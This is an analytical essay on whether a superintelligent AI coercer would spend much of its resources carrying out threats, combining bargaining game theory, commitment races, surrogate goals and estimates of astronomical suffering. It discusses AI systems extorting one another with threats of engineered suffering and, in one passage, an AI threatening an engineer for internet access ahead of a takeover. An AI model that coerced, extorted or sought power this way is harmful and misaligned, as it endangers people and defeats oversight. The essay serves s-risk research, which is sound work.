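# How much of its resources would a superintelligent coercer spend on carrying out a threat?

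## Threats between powerful AI systems

An agent makes a threat when it says it will damage something another agent cares about unless the other gives something up. States, criminals and firms all do this, and researchers who study advanced AI think that AI systems with conflicting goals could do it too. Some of them worry that a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human at nearly every task, might carry out its threat if refused, and that the harm might consist of suffering it creates on purpose. The risk of such suffering on an astronomical scale is called an s-risk. Skeptics reply that carrying out a threat uses up resources and earns nothing back, so a sensible system would spend only a small share of its resources on it. Judging that reply requires knowing how threats work, most of which can be shown with examples involving small sums of money.

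### The parties and their moves

The coercer makes the threat, and the target must concede or refuse. The demand is what the coercer wants, and its size is how much the target would lose by conceding. Execution means carrying out the threat after the target has refused. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) add the condition that the threatened act harms the target and would otherwise be of no interest to the coercer. In their example, a business owner's rival threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless the owner leaves the local market. If the owner stays, the rival may end up wasting the money just to make the owner worse off.

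The following sections use an example from Tobias Baumann's *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*. Alice and Bob each own $10,000 and value money linearly, so an extra dollar is worth the same to them however many they have. Alice can press a button that destroys everything Bob owns, but pressing it costs her $500. She first chooses whether to threaten to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000. If she makes the threat, Bob concedes or refuses. If he refuses, Alice chooses whether to press the button. The game can therefore end with Bob paying, with Alice pressing the button, or with neither.

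| Outcome | What happens | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concession | Bob pays the $1,000 | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| No execution | Alice makes no threat, or Bob refuses and she does not press | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Execution | Bob refuses and Alice presses | $9,500 | $0 |

Alice does best if Bob concedes, Bob does best if nothing happens, and both do worst if Alice carries out the threat. Together they own $20,000 if nothing happens. A concession only transfers some of that money from Bob to Alice, while execution destroys more than half of it, leaving $9,500. Each dollar Alice spends on execution does $20 of harm to Bob, and Baumann calls this ratio of harm to spending the threat ratio.

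Whether Bob should pay depends on how likely he thinks Alice is to press if he refuses. That probability, as the target estimates it, is the threat's credibility. If Bob puts it at 10 percent, refusing has an expected cost of $1,000, the same as paying.

Once Bob has refused, pressing the button gains Alice nothing and leaves her with $9,500 instead of $10,000. If she considers only future consequences, she won't press it, and if Bob knows this, he will refuse. To be believed, she needs a commitment, an arrangement that makes an agent follow through even when it would later prefer not to. People use rough substitutes, such as staking their reputation on following through or carrying out part of the threat early. Software might be able to make a true commitment. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, points out that an AI system could bind itself by altering its own code,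 whereas a human can hardly form a lifelong resolve on a whim.

Targets can commit as well. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann gives the example of the United States, which has a public policy of never giving in to terrorists' ransom demands. The government would lose face by breaking this policy, which makes its refusal easier to believe. It isn't obvious which side gains more from commitment. Baumann imagines two agents, Alice and Bob, that can read each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly. Alice might foresee that Bob will refuse and never make the threat. Or she might verifiably commit to going through with the threat, and Bob, foreseeing this, would pay. Both outcomes are consistent, and Baumann finds no clear solution even in this idealized case. When only one side can predict the other, the worse predictor may even have the advantage. If Bob can read Alice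 but she can't read him, she can make commitments that he can verify, but he can't make commitments that she can verify.

### Extortion, trade and retaliation

Alice is extorting Bob, but the situation closely resembles a bargain. If she carries out the threat, she ends up with $9,500 and Bob with nothing. If Bob instead pays her $1,000 and she leaves the button alone, she is $1,500 better off than if she had carried it out and he is $9,000 better off, so both should prefer the deal. Baumann agrees that the payoffs have the same structure as bargaining over gains from trade.

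To separate trade from extortion, he uses a different baseline, the "default option", which is roughly what an agent would have done if it were simply pursuing its own ends. By default, Alice doesn't press the button, because pressing it costs her $500 and brings her nothing. Compared with that default, Bob's payment leaves her $1,000 better off and him $1,000 worse off. In a trade, the agents change what they do in a way that leaves both better off than the default. In extortion, one agent threatens to make another worse off than the default unless the other hands something over, though carrying out the threat would usually leave the threatener worse off too.

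Retaliation also harms both sides, but it responds to something harmful or uncooperative that the other side has done. A counterthreat is a target's threat to retaliate if another agent threatens or harms it. In Baumann's example, Bob also has a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If Bob is certain to press it whenever Alice presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 and him $11,000 in total (his balance can go below zero). Alice could still gain only $1,000, so her potential loss is now two and a half times her potential gain.

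The default is hard to define, as Baumann admits. Some laws punish people who fail to help in an emergency. If a perfectly selfish person would by default walk past, such a law uses a threat of harm to extract effort, which is technically extortion. Hardly anyone objects to it on that ground. He thinks this is because people condemn extortion for leaving most agents worse off, whereas a duty to rescue leaves the average person better off.

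How much a coercer would spend depends less on the moral label than on what Alice would have done anyway. Suppose she hated Bob enough to pay $500 for his ruin. She would then press the button by default, and carrying out the threat would no longer leave her worse off on balance. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton describes a range of such preferences among AGIs (AI systems with general abilities at or above the human level). A spiteful agent loses resources in a conflict like any other agent, but its satisfaction at the other side's losses partly makes up for this. Clifton thinks the extreme case, in which conflict doesn't leave an agent any worse off, is unlikely on its face. The skeptics' argument concerns an Alice who feels no spite, wants the money and would rather not press the button.

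### Why a threat might involve suffering

Bob's money stands for whatever the target values. To gain leverage, a coercer has to threaten something the target doesn't want to lose, and the coercer's own feelings about that thing matter little. If the target cares about the welfare of other beings, a coercer can gain leverage by threatening to make them suffer, even if the coercer is indifferent to suffering.

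DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* lists such threats among the ways AI systems could deliberately cause s-risks. When systems with different goals fail to reach a compromise, they may create something bad as a tactic, although none of them wants the harm for its own sake. The guide separates this from cases in which an agent does want suffering, such as a sadistic dictator who gains control of advanced technology, or an AI system that develops a preference for hurting others during training. This implies that compassion makes a target vulnerable to this kind of threat. A target that did not care about suffering would concede nothing to prevent it, so the coercer would have to threaten something else.

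A proposed safeguard called a surrogate goal also relies on the coercer being indifferent to the harm itself. Oesterheld and colleagues describe an owner who makes an AI agent mind a coercer burning $100 of its own money exactly as much as it minds the coercer spending $100 on hostile advertising. The coercer can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting its way. If the agent refuses and the coercer carries out the threat, the owner is unharmed. The scheme would be unlikely to work against a coercer that wanted to harm the owner.

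The victims of an executed threat could include digital minds, which are minds that run as software, as well as humans and animals. A system with enough computing power might run enormous numbers of digital minds. Philosophers dispute whether such minds could suffer. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) reject the views of John Searle and Ned Block and hold that the right computations would be conscious on silicon as well as in a brain, but they acknowledge "considerable disagreement" about what makes any system conscious.

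### Why rational agents execute threats

Alice and Bob would both prefer either of the other outcomes to the threat being carried out, so it may seem that two clever agents would never reach that outcome.

Political scientists have studied this puzzle in war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, observes that both sides always lose something by fighting, so afterwards both would have been better off agreeing to the same result without the fight. He sets aside explanations that blame irrational leaders, or leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while others suffer the losses, and asks what could still stop rational states from finding the deal. He is convinced by two explanations. The first is that states have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. The second is that they may be unable to commit to a settlement that one of them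 would later want to break. Clifton applies both to AI systems and adds miscoordination, especially when each side makes a commitment before it knows the other's.

The button shows how private information does its damage. Suppose Alice has a device that will press it automatically if Bob refuses, and suppose she is unsure whether he is the sort of person who pays. If she thinks he will concede with probability *q*, the threat is worth

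1,000*q* − 500(1 − *q*)

dollars to her, which is positive whenever *q* is above one third. So she can rationally make the threat while thinking a refusal more likely than not. If Bob then refuses, the device goes off and she loses $500 on what was, given what she knew, a reasonable gamble.

Bob could warn Alice that he will never pay, but she would learn little from this, because he would gain from seeming stubborn and so would say the same thing even if he fully intended to pay. Bob also has reason to doubt Alice, since she would want him to believe in the device even if she didn't have one. If he thinks there is a 5 percent chance that it is real, refusing costs him $500 in expectation and paying costs him $1,000, so he refuses even though the device may be real.

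Fearon's commitment problem also has a counterpart here, because Alice still has the button after Bob pays. Unless she can bind herself not to make a second demand, paying the $1,000 gains him very little, and he may do better to refuse even if he believes the threat.

Miscoordination can happen without bluffing. Kokotajlo explains it through the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other must now swerve or crash. Committing first is an advantage, so both drivers have a reason to commit before they have learned much about each other, and sometimes both throw out their wheels at once. In the money example, Alice sets up her device and Bob binds himself to refuse all threats, each without knowing what the other has done. When they find out, neither can undo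 it. Kokotajlo also imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies heavily but have slightly different ideas of a fair division. When they meet years later, each sees the other's demand as bullying, and they are locked into all-out war. He presents this as a danger worth studying but says he does not regard it as the default outcome.

More intelligence would help with some of this. Clifton suggests that AI systems might let their counterparts inspect copies of them, which would settle doubts about what they have committed to, or might jointly build a successor system whose goal is to honor a treaty. But he says these remedies could fail. Early systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can redesign themselves, or they might be racing one another and unwilling to spend the time. A very complex agent's willingness to fight might depend on facts too intricate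 to prove to anyone. Even perfect transparency would not rule out incompatible commitments, because agents will sometimes have to commit while still uncertain about the commitments of others. Conditional commitments, under which the parties bargain again if their first demands clash, would reduce that danger but not remove it.

Better ways to make commitments could also make matters worse. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that agents able to make believable promises may also be able to make believable threats, which would make extortion easier. Clifton adds that coercers who expect to be believed might commit to threats more often, which could increase the total losses from conflict.

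## The argument that little would be spent on execution

An Alice who feels no spite loses $500 by pressing the button and gains nothing from it once Bob has refused. Skeptics generalize from that loss. If carrying out a threat is a waste, a superintelligent coercer will waste as little as it can, and the suffering that results will be small. Written out in steps, the argument has four premises:

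1. Once the target has refused, execution gains the coercer nothing directly and uses resources it wants for its own goals.
2. A coercer therefore chooses the cheapest threat that works.
3. The cheapest threat that works takes a small share of the coercer's resources.
4. A small share yields suffering far below astronomical scale.

If all four hold, executed threats might still do terrible harm, but they would not be an s-risk.

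The numbered version is a reconstruction. Skeptics have mostly made the point in passing, in footnotes and forum comments, and the closest remarks each contain only one or two of the premises. Caution may be part of the reason. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that there is very little public writing on threats. They explain that people are reluctant to publish what they know because learning about the topic can sometimes make threats more likely.

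### Who has argued this way

A clear source for Premise 1 is a 2014 comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who founded the forum LessWrong. The comment, which appears in the LessWrong article *Roko's basilisk*, responds to a thought experiment in which a future AI system punishes people who foresaw it and did not help to create it. Yudkowsky objects that the system would have no incentive to follow through, because "it just expends resources at no gain to itself". The people it wanted to influence would already have acted, so punishing them could not change what they did. He adds that such a system would much prefer to have people believe the threat and then spend nothing on carrying it out.

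This preference for bluffing matters less when both parties are advanced AI systems. The humans in the thought experiment know almost nothing about the system that threatens them, so it doesn't need to intend to carry out its threat. Yudkowsky allows that two AI systems that know enough about each other might be able to cooperate, each confident that the other won't cheat. By the same reasoning, a coercer whose code the target can read may be unable to bluff, and could then only make threats it intended to carry out.

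Premise 3 most closely resembles a remark in Brauner and Grosse-Holz's *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They grant that an agent indifferent to suffering might create suffering minds to blackmail an altruistic agent. But they reason that, because uncooperative acts are bad for everyone, these scenarios "in expectation seem to involve ...". More broadly, they predict that in futures run by selfish agents, or by agents whose goals have nothing to do with human values, most resources would go to things that humans don't care about, and very few to deliberately producing things that humans would consider bad.

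Neither remark comes with a model or an estimate of the share. Spending could be small "in expectation" because the share is always small, or because a large share is possible but unlikely. If a coercer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of spending half of its resources on execution, its expected spending is only 0.05 percent of them, but that small chance is of exactly the outcome that worries people about s-risks. Premise 3 is the stronger claim that the share would be small even when a coercer does carry out its threat.

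### Why execution looks like a waste

The simplest support for premise 1 is opportunity cost, the value of what else the coercer could have done with the same resources. Alice could have kept her $500, and an AI system could have used the energy and computing power for its own goals. If the system values resources linearly, as Alice values money, each unit is worth the same to it however many it has, so wasting a given amount is just as bad for it when it is richer.

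Execution may also destroy a trading partner. Suppose Alice and Bob each earn $200 a year from trading with each other and expect to continue for another ten years. If she ruins him, she loses $2,000 of future income on top of the $500, so pressing the button costs her five times as much. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann notes that threats rule out future trade with the target and can also make other agents less cooperative. Superintelligence could raise these losses by making trade more valuable. In the Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill expect it to allow ironclad contracts and to make the costs of arranging a deal tiny compared with the gains.

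Some of this loss comes from making the threat, though, rather than carrying it out. If Bob stops doing business with Alice as soon as she threatens him, she has already lost his trade by the time he refuses, and pressing the button costs her only the original $500. Lost trade is therefore a good reason not to threaten people, but once Bob has refused, it gives Alice a reason not to press the button only if their relationship could still recover.

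Opportunity cost and lost trade are also likely to matter most to different kinds of coercer. The Forethought essay argues that gains from trade look least likely between agents that value resources linearly and care about the distant future as much as the present. Each may want to use the same resources in its own very particular way, so a compromise would achieve little more for either than dividing them up. An agent like this bears the full opportunity cost of execution but may have little trade to lose. An agent whose main goals are easy to satisfy could have much to gain from trade, and enough spare resources that it would hardly miss those spent on execution.

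Other agents' responses can add to what a coercer loses by carrying out a threat. In *Surrogate goals and private information*, Baumann (2019) models a coercer that knows how much it would lose through damage to its reputation or third parties' reactions if it followed through, while the target does not know. The target may then refuse because it wrongly believes the coercer would lose too much by following through.

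This argument assumes that, after the target refuses, the coercer chooses what to do only by what its action will cause, an approach philosophers call causal decision theory. Yudkowsky warns in his comment in *Roko's basilisk* that there are other decision theories. Under some of them, an agent follows the policy that works best overall, including through its effect on other agents' predictions of what it will do. A coercer that reasons this way might carry out a threat because being the kind of agent that does so made a concession more likely. A target that reasons this way might refuse, because a target that predictably refuses is less attractive to threaten. According to the article, an agent that can keep a promise of this kind is therefore not necessarily open to blackmail. So premise 1 is secure for a coercer that follows causal decision theory and has made no commitment, but open to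 dispute for other agents.

If premise 1 is read strictly, the coercer would spend nothing on execution, and the other three premises would be unnecessary. Skeptics still need them because commitments or mistakes could lead a coercer to carry out a threat anyway.

### Choosing a cheap threat

A coercer that expects to carry out its threat at least some of the time has a reason to limit what it spends on doing so. Any harm beyond what is needed to make the target concede uses more resources and gains the coercer nothing. In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Baumann compares what a coercer could gain with what it could lose. In one example, Alice could gain $1,000 and lose $500, a ratio of 2. If carrying out the threat cost her $5,000, the ratio would fall to 0.2 and her threat would be much less plausible. A bigger threat puts more pressure on the target but lowers this ratio,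 so he thinks a coercer that can choose the size of its threat would not necessarily choose an enormous one. He presents this as an intuition and asks for a better formal account.

Elsewhere, Baumann gives reasons a coercer might spend more. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, he says that a coercer might, depending on the circumstances, want to make its threat as big as possible to force the target to give in. He adds in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that preparing a threat can take a lot of resources. This makes extortion less attractive, but it could also lead those who still attempt it to increase both the threat and the demand.

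Premise 2 also doesn't imply that the harm would be small, because even the threat that takes the fewest resources to carry out can be devastating. If Alice owns only the one button, that threat is to ruin Bob.

The case for premise 3 similarly rests on the fact that, with a threat ratio of 20, Alice can threaten Bob with a loss much larger than her demand while risking only 5 percent of her wealth. The share of wealth a coercer must risk depends on the size of the demand and on how efficiently the coercer can do harm. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's remark about uncooperative acts does not establish either of these.

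### Threatened harm and executed harm

The harm a coercer threatens is often very different in size from the harm it actually does. If Bob gives in, Alice does no harm, however frightening her threat was. She also does none if he refuses and she was bluffing. A bluffer has no reason to keep the threat small, since a larger one is just as easy to announce, although Bob may find it harder to believe.

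Large threats can therefore change who controls the future without causing any of the threatened suffering. In the Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people with the correct moral views may be less willing than others to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat. This would be a grave loss, but the skeptics' argument concerns only the suffering caused by carrying out threats.

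A coercer can also leave execution to chance. Schwarz and Sonin (2004) modeled an aggressor that threatens war to get concessions from a weaker party, when neither side can bind itself to keep its word. They found that the aggressor's bargaining power increases greatly if it can make probabilistic threats, for instance by visibly doing something that might start a war.

Alice could do this by building a device that has a 20 percent chance of pressing the button if Bob refuses. Refusing would then cost him $2,000 on average, still twice what she is demanding, while her own expected cost after a refusal would fall from $500 to $100. But if the device does press the button, Bob still loses everything and Alice still loses the full $500.

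Three quantities determine what a coercer should expect to spend. Let *s* be the share of its resources that complete execution would take, *p* the probability that the threat ends in execution, and *f* the average fraction it completes once it has begun. Its expected execution share is then

*s* × *p* × *f*.

For Alice, *s* is 5 percent. If execution begins in one case out of ten and she completes half of it on average, her expected share is 0.25 percent, or $25. Skeptics can cite any of the three factors to explain why spending would be low, but only *s* and *f* limit the harm once execution begins.

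### Stopping partway

The factor *f* matters if execution takes time. No published source appears to develop this part of the skeptical case, so it is also a reconstruction, though it follows naturally from premise 1.

Suppose that Alice's button works gradually. Each day she holds it down costs her $50 and destroys $1,000 of Bob's money, so ruining him takes ten days. Bob refuses to pay, and she begins. After one day she has spent $50 and can reconsider. If he now offers to pay, she can accept and stop. If she becomes convinced that he will never pay, she should also stop, because spending the remaining $450 would gain her nothing. She has reason to continue only while she thinks further losses might change his mind.

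Alice's leverage also shrinks as she carries out the threat. At the start, paying $1,000 would save Bob from losing $10,000. After nine days he has only $1,000 left, and paying would cost him all of it. A rational Alice would probably give up well before then, having done only part of what she threatened. Her leverage shrinks because Bob's money runs out, so a threat of harm with no natural end might keep its leverage for much longer.

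Bob can work all this out in advance, which is a problem for the skeptic's argument. If he expects Alice to stop after one day, refusing will cost him about $1,000, the same as paying, so the threat gives him little reason to pay. A coercer that wants the target to believe the whole threat therefore has a reason to give up the option of stopping before it makes its demand. Alice could, for example, hand the button to a machine that will hold it down for ten days even if she changes her mind. The skeptic's argument then no longer applies, because the option of stopping limits execution only if the coercer keeps it.

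### From a small share to a small amount of suffering

The first three premises, if right, limit only what the coercer spends. Premise 4 is needed to get from a limit on spending to a limit on suffering. It has the least support of any premise in the published remarks and is mostly a reconstruction.

One argument that the coercer would spend little on execution is based on the resources its victims would require. If the coercer has to create the minds it threatens to harm and keep them in existence, the harm will last only as long as it keeps supplying those resources. A commenter in an online discussion of s-risks guessed that such harm would be much more limited in scale than a process that could sustain and copy itself. In a later edit, the commenter recognized that digital minds could run on existing general-purpose computers. The coercer would still need computing time, but it would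 not have to build anything special first.

The edit makes the original guess much less reassuring. The argument now shows only that a coercer that spends very little on execution will cause much less suffering than one that devotes everything to it. That is true, but a small fraction of the worst possible total could still be an enormous amount of suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz themselves think that minds designed for intense experience might produce orders of magnitude more of it from the same resources than minds designed for other work.

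### Executing a threat for the sake of reputation

Premise 1 is only that execution gains the coercer nothing *directly*. Alice can't undo Bob's refusal by pressing the button, but other people may be watching, and the next person she threatens will have more reason to believe her if she presses it than if she backs down.

Suppose ten people in Bob's position are watching, and Alice plans to demand $1,000 from each of them later. If ruining Bob makes each of them 5 percentage points more likely to pay, it brings in an extra $500 on average, which is what it costs her. Any larger effect makes execution profitable. If only one person is watching, the effect would have to be 50 percentage points for her to break even. If there is nobody left to threaten, she has no reputational reason to press.

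A coercer might also execute a threat to discourage people from defending themselves. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann considers targets that alter their own goals so that coercers gain less from threatening them. Coercers might punish this change to deter others from making it, and he worries that they would do so by harming what the target originally cared about.

Reputation can also be a reason not to carry out a threat. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann says that members of the mafia might gain respect by going through with threats, but that doing so among agents who never give in and are quick to punish extortion would only make enemies. He expects the effects on reputation to be bad for the coercer in most cases, but says this is far from clear.

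How much this weakens premise 1 depends on how often superintelligent systems would threaten one another, and who would find out. Baumann imagines an AI system that demands internet access from an engineer and threatens to harm him after it has taken over the world. He thinks reputation hardly matters here because this is close to a one-time encounter. He also doubts that the system could make its threat believable, since it would have no reason to follow through once it had won. But in a world where many powerful systems deal with each other repeatedly, a coercer might expect its future demands to be worth far more than the resources used in one execution. It could then rationally spend a lot on carrying out a threat to make those demands succeed. It would have less need to make an example of anyone if the next target could inspect its commitments directly by reading its code.

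### Which premises the main replies dispute

Reputation gives the coercer a reason to carry out its threat after a refusal, but this doesn't show that it would spend a large share of its resources doing so. Three other replies address the amount more directly. One is that coercers size their threats to what is at stake. This is an objection to premise 3, because a demand for a large part of the target's resources may need a large threat behind it. It is also an objection to premise 2 if a coercer can win a better bargain by threatening more than the minimum.

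The reply that automated execution takes few resources is compatible with the share being small. It is an objection to the weight placed on resource use in premise 1 and to the expectation that a coercer would stop partway. It also challenges premise 4, because more efficient execution means more harm from the same share. The reply that commitments can grow over time is an objection to both premises 2 and 3, since a coercer might begin with a threat that takes few resources to carry out and end up bound to one that takes far more. Premise 4 can also be challenged without assuming any change in the coercer's behavior, since the result depends on how much the coercer owns and on what counts as astronomical.

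## A small share and an astronomical amount

The 5 percent that Alice would spend on execution is $500. For a system that controlled the Sun's entire output, 5 percent would be about a trillion times the power humanity uses today. Researchers have used two standards for astronomical suffering, and whether premise 4 holds for a coercer with those resources depends heavily on which one is applied.

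### Comparing suffering with the past or the future

The absolute standard compares suffering with past suffering. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines an s-risk as a risk of severe suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". Suffering on that scale would count whatever the rest of the future was like, even if nearly everyone else alive at the time were happy.

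The current version of the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) uses the stricter, relative standard, which requires the suffering to be significant compared with all expected future suffering, or at least the part our actions can affect. The stricter standard is useful because, if the future holds vastly more minds than the past, many events could exceed all past suffering, and a term that covered all of them wouldn't help anyone decide which to prevent first.

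Sotala and Gloor also sort bad futures by how suffering compares with happiness. In an astronomical suffering outcome, a fraction of the population suffers enough to exceed all the suffering in Earth's history. In a net suffering outcome, people whose lives are mostly suffering outnumber people whose lives are mostly happy. If a very large civilization used 5 percent of its resources to carry out a threat and the rest to support happy lives, the result could be an astronomical suffering outcome but not a net suffering outcome.

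Skeptics have not specified which standard they mean. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's remark that threats would involve few resources fits the relative standard better, because they were asking whether the future is likely to be good on the whole. For that question, it matters that threats would take up only a small part of the future. It doesn't follow that the suffering would be small compared with all the suffering in history.

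### How many minds a star could support

Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. It comes from Nick Bostrom's essay *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Bostrom takes estimates that a planet-sized computer powered by a star could perform 10⁴² operations per second and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer. Dividing the first by the second gives 10²⁵ minds running at the same time.

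Both figures are estimates, but we can check them roughly against today's hardware. A current AI chip performs around 10¹⁵ operations per second on about a kilowatt, and the Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. At that efficiency, the Sun could power 4 × 10²¹ minds. Bostrom's figures therefore assume computers about 2,500 times as efficient as today's, which seems reasonable to expect from superintelligent engineers.

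Suppose a coercer that controls one star spends a billionth of its resources on execution. A billionth of 10²⁵ is 10¹⁶ minds. Roughly 10¹¹ humans have ever been born, so the coercer could create 100,000 minds for each of them. The two populations are equal when the share is

10¹¹ ÷ 10²⁵ = 10⁻¹⁴,

or one part in a hundred trillion. With today's chips, the break-even share would be about one part in 40 billion. The absolute standard asks for suffering that *vastly* exceeds the past, so equality isn't enough. But even if "vastly" means a thousand times as much, Bostrom's figures put the required share at only 10⁻¹¹.

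The result depends heavily on whether the victims can be digital. In the same essay, Bostrom gives a more cautious figure that assumes only biological people, and he supposes that an average star could sustain about 10¹⁰ of them. The table compares the two cases for a coercer with one star and for one with a galaxy of 10¹¹ stars.

| | One star | One galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds it could support | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
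| Share that matches all humans ever born | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻²⁵ |
| Biological humans it could support | 10¹⁰ | 10²¹ |
| Share that matches all humans ever born | Not possible | 10⁻¹⁰ |

If only biological beings can suffer, a billionth of a star's resources supports ten people, so premise 4 is safe for a coercer with one star. It isn't safe for a coercer with a galaxy, because a billionth of a galaxy's resources could support ten times as many people as have ever been born. Sotala and Gloor cite research suggesting that humanity could eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies.

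A coercer confined to Earth would have far less computing power. With ten million of today's AI chips, it could perform 10²² operations per second, enough to run 100,000 minds by Bostrom's figure for the brain. Even if it used all of that capacity to carry out the threat, it would need tens of millions of years to match the total time that humans have lived. The absolute standard would therefore be easy to meet for a civilization that has spread through space, but very hard for the first generations of powerful AI systems.

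Skeptics could repair premise 4 by stating it in terms of amounts instead of shares. A coercer that wants a modest concession might spend the same amount whether it owned one star or a billion, so its share would shrink as it grew richer. The table shows roughly how small that share would have to be. No skeptic has defended a share anywhere near 10⁻¹⁴, let alone 10⁻²⁵, in a published version of the argument.

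### What a head count leaves out

A count of minds leaves out how long they exist. If past humans lived for 30 years on average, together they lived for about 3 trillion years. A population of 10¹⁶ would live through that many years in under three hours. The possibility that a coercer might stop partway is therefore less reassuring, because one that gave up after the first day could already have exceeded the total years humans have lived.

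The head count also doesn't measure how much each mind suffers. Most people's lives have not consisted mainly of suffering, but a coercer carrying out its threat would create minds in order to make them suffer. Sotala and Gloor add that future technology might create states of mind worse than any possible with present biology. Both points suggest that the head count understates the harm.

Animals make the absolute standard harder to reach, because it covers all suffering on Earth, not only that of humans. According to figures that DiGiovanni cites, people have killed at least 10 billion land animals a year for meat since 1970, and were killing about 70 billion a year by 2020. That makes at least five times as many animals in half a century as there have ever been humans. Wild animals are far more numerous. By a commonly quoted estimate, about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any one time. If that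 number has held for 400 million years, insects have lived for 4 × 10²⁷ years in total. If each of those years counts as much as a year of a digital mind's life, a billionth of a star would need 400 billion years to match them.

Few people would count an insect's life so heavily, and many doubt that insects suffer at all. But on a broad view of animal suffering, premise 4 could hold for a coercer with one star. A coercer with a galaxy could still match the insects' total in four years with a billionth of its resources.

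Doubt about whether digital minds can suffer affects the result differently from uncertainty about the other quantities. A 10 percent chance that they can would reduce the expected number of victims from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁵, still 10,000 times the number of humans ever born. But this figure is an average of an enormous harm and no harm, because either all of these minds could suffer or none could. Sotala and Gloor point out that the answer may also vary between kinds of software. If suffering requires a specific kind of self-model, as one theory they cite proposes, fewer programs would be capable of it. This is less reassuring about threats than about accidental suffering, because a coercer would have a reason to choose minds that the target believes can suffer. If the target is wrong, the threat may still work, but carrying it out would cause no suffering.

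### Small shares under each standard

Two people in an online discussion of s-risks disagreed mostly about the definition. The first wrote that there were few plausible paths to s-risks, since an amoral AI system would have little reason to prefer human suffering to human nonexistence. The second replied that the future will have so much more computing power that even a proportionally small amount of suffering could exceed all the suffering on Earth so far. The second person said that if an intergalactic civilization used 0.01 percent of its resources to run programs that contained suffering, such as simulations of nature or very realistic video games, this would certainly be an s-risk judged by the absolute amount of suffering. The second person would have agreed with the original claim if it had been about futures that devote a large proportion of computing power to creating suffering.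 The first accepted the point and narrowed the claim to the biggest s-risks, those with widespread optimization for suffering.

For a single star, 0.01 percent comes to 10²¹ minds, or 10 billion for every human ever born. Alice's 5 percent is 500 times larger. A skeptic who concedes that a coercer with a star might spend even 0.01 percent on execution can no longer hold premise 4 under the absolute standard, unless they can defend it by appealing to animals or to doubts about digital minds.

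Skeptics have a stronger case under the relative standard, though not as strong as its name suggests. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already has 10³⁵ happy ones. Only one being in ten billion is unhappy, but the event still counts as an s-risk. This is because the standard is relative to the other *suffering* in the future, and a future full of happy beings may contain very little suffering.

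Suppose people expect 0.01 percent of future resources to go to activities that involve suffering, leaving threats aside. If carrying out a threat took 1 percent of resources and produced as much suffering per unit of resources, it would cause 100 times as much suffering as everything else. Even a 1 in 100 chance of this would double the expected total. If people expected the share without threats to be 10 percent, carrying out the threat would add only a tenth to the total, or a thousandth in expectation. The less suffering people expect from other sources, the more easily an executed threat meets the relative standard.

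In part of the guide, DiGiovanni instead asks whether suffering would be significant compared with "the scale of the long-term future as a whole". This wording suits the skeptics best, because a tiny share of resources might not qualify even if there were little other suffering. But it raises the problem of comparing suffering with everything else the future contains, including happiness.

### What happens if execution takes 1 percent

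Moorhouse and MacAskill make this comparison in a footnote to the Forethought essay *Convergence and Compromise*. They suppose that executed threats take up 1 percent of all resources and that each threat is as bad as possible. The loss then depends on how heavily bad things such as suffering weigh against good things such as happiness.

Let *x* be the fraction of all resources that goes to execution, and *w* the amount of good needed to make up for the harm done by an equal quantity of resources. If everything else goes to the best possible use, the future's value, as a fraction of the best it could be, is

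(1 − *x*) − *w* × *x*.

If *x* is 1 percent and goods and bads have equal weight, the good part is worth 99 percent and the bad part subtracts 1 percent, leaving 98 percent. The future loses two percentage points, one because the resources did no good and one because they did harm. If bads weigh 100 times as much as goods, the good part is still worth 99 percent, but the bad part subtracts 100 percent. The result is −1 percent, which is worse than a future with nothing good or bad in it.

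| Weight of bads | Value if execution takes 0.01% | Value if it takes 1% | Value if it takes 5% | Share at which value reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to goods | 99.98% | 98% | 90% | 50% |
| 10 times | 99.89% | 89% | 45% | About 9% |
| 100 times | 98.99% | −1% | −405% | About 1% |

The 0.01 percent share easily qualified as an s-risk under the absolute standard, but here it lowers the value of the future by barely one percentage point, even at the heaviest weight in the table. A skeptic could reasonably say that a share with so little effect should count as small.

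The shares in the table are fractions of all resources, while the execution share is a fraction of what the coercer owns. A coercer with a tenth of the world's resources would have to spend 10 percent of what it owns for execution to reach 1 percent of the total. One with a hundredth would have to spend everything it owns. Execution could also reach 1 percent if many coercers each spent a little, so a limit on one coercer's spending doesn't by itself limit the total.

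The calculation also assumes that the remaining 99 percent of resources goes to the best possible use, which Moorhouse and MacAskill do not expect. According to their essay, MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5 to 10 percent of what it could be. If the resources not spent on carrying out threats achieve 10 percent of their potential, they contribute 9.9 percentage points. Carrying out threats, at a weight of 10, subtracts 10 points, making the future slightly negative. This is a rough use of the estimate, which averages over many possible futures and may already allow for some threats. But it suggests that a weight far below 100 could make spending 1 percent on threats disastrous.

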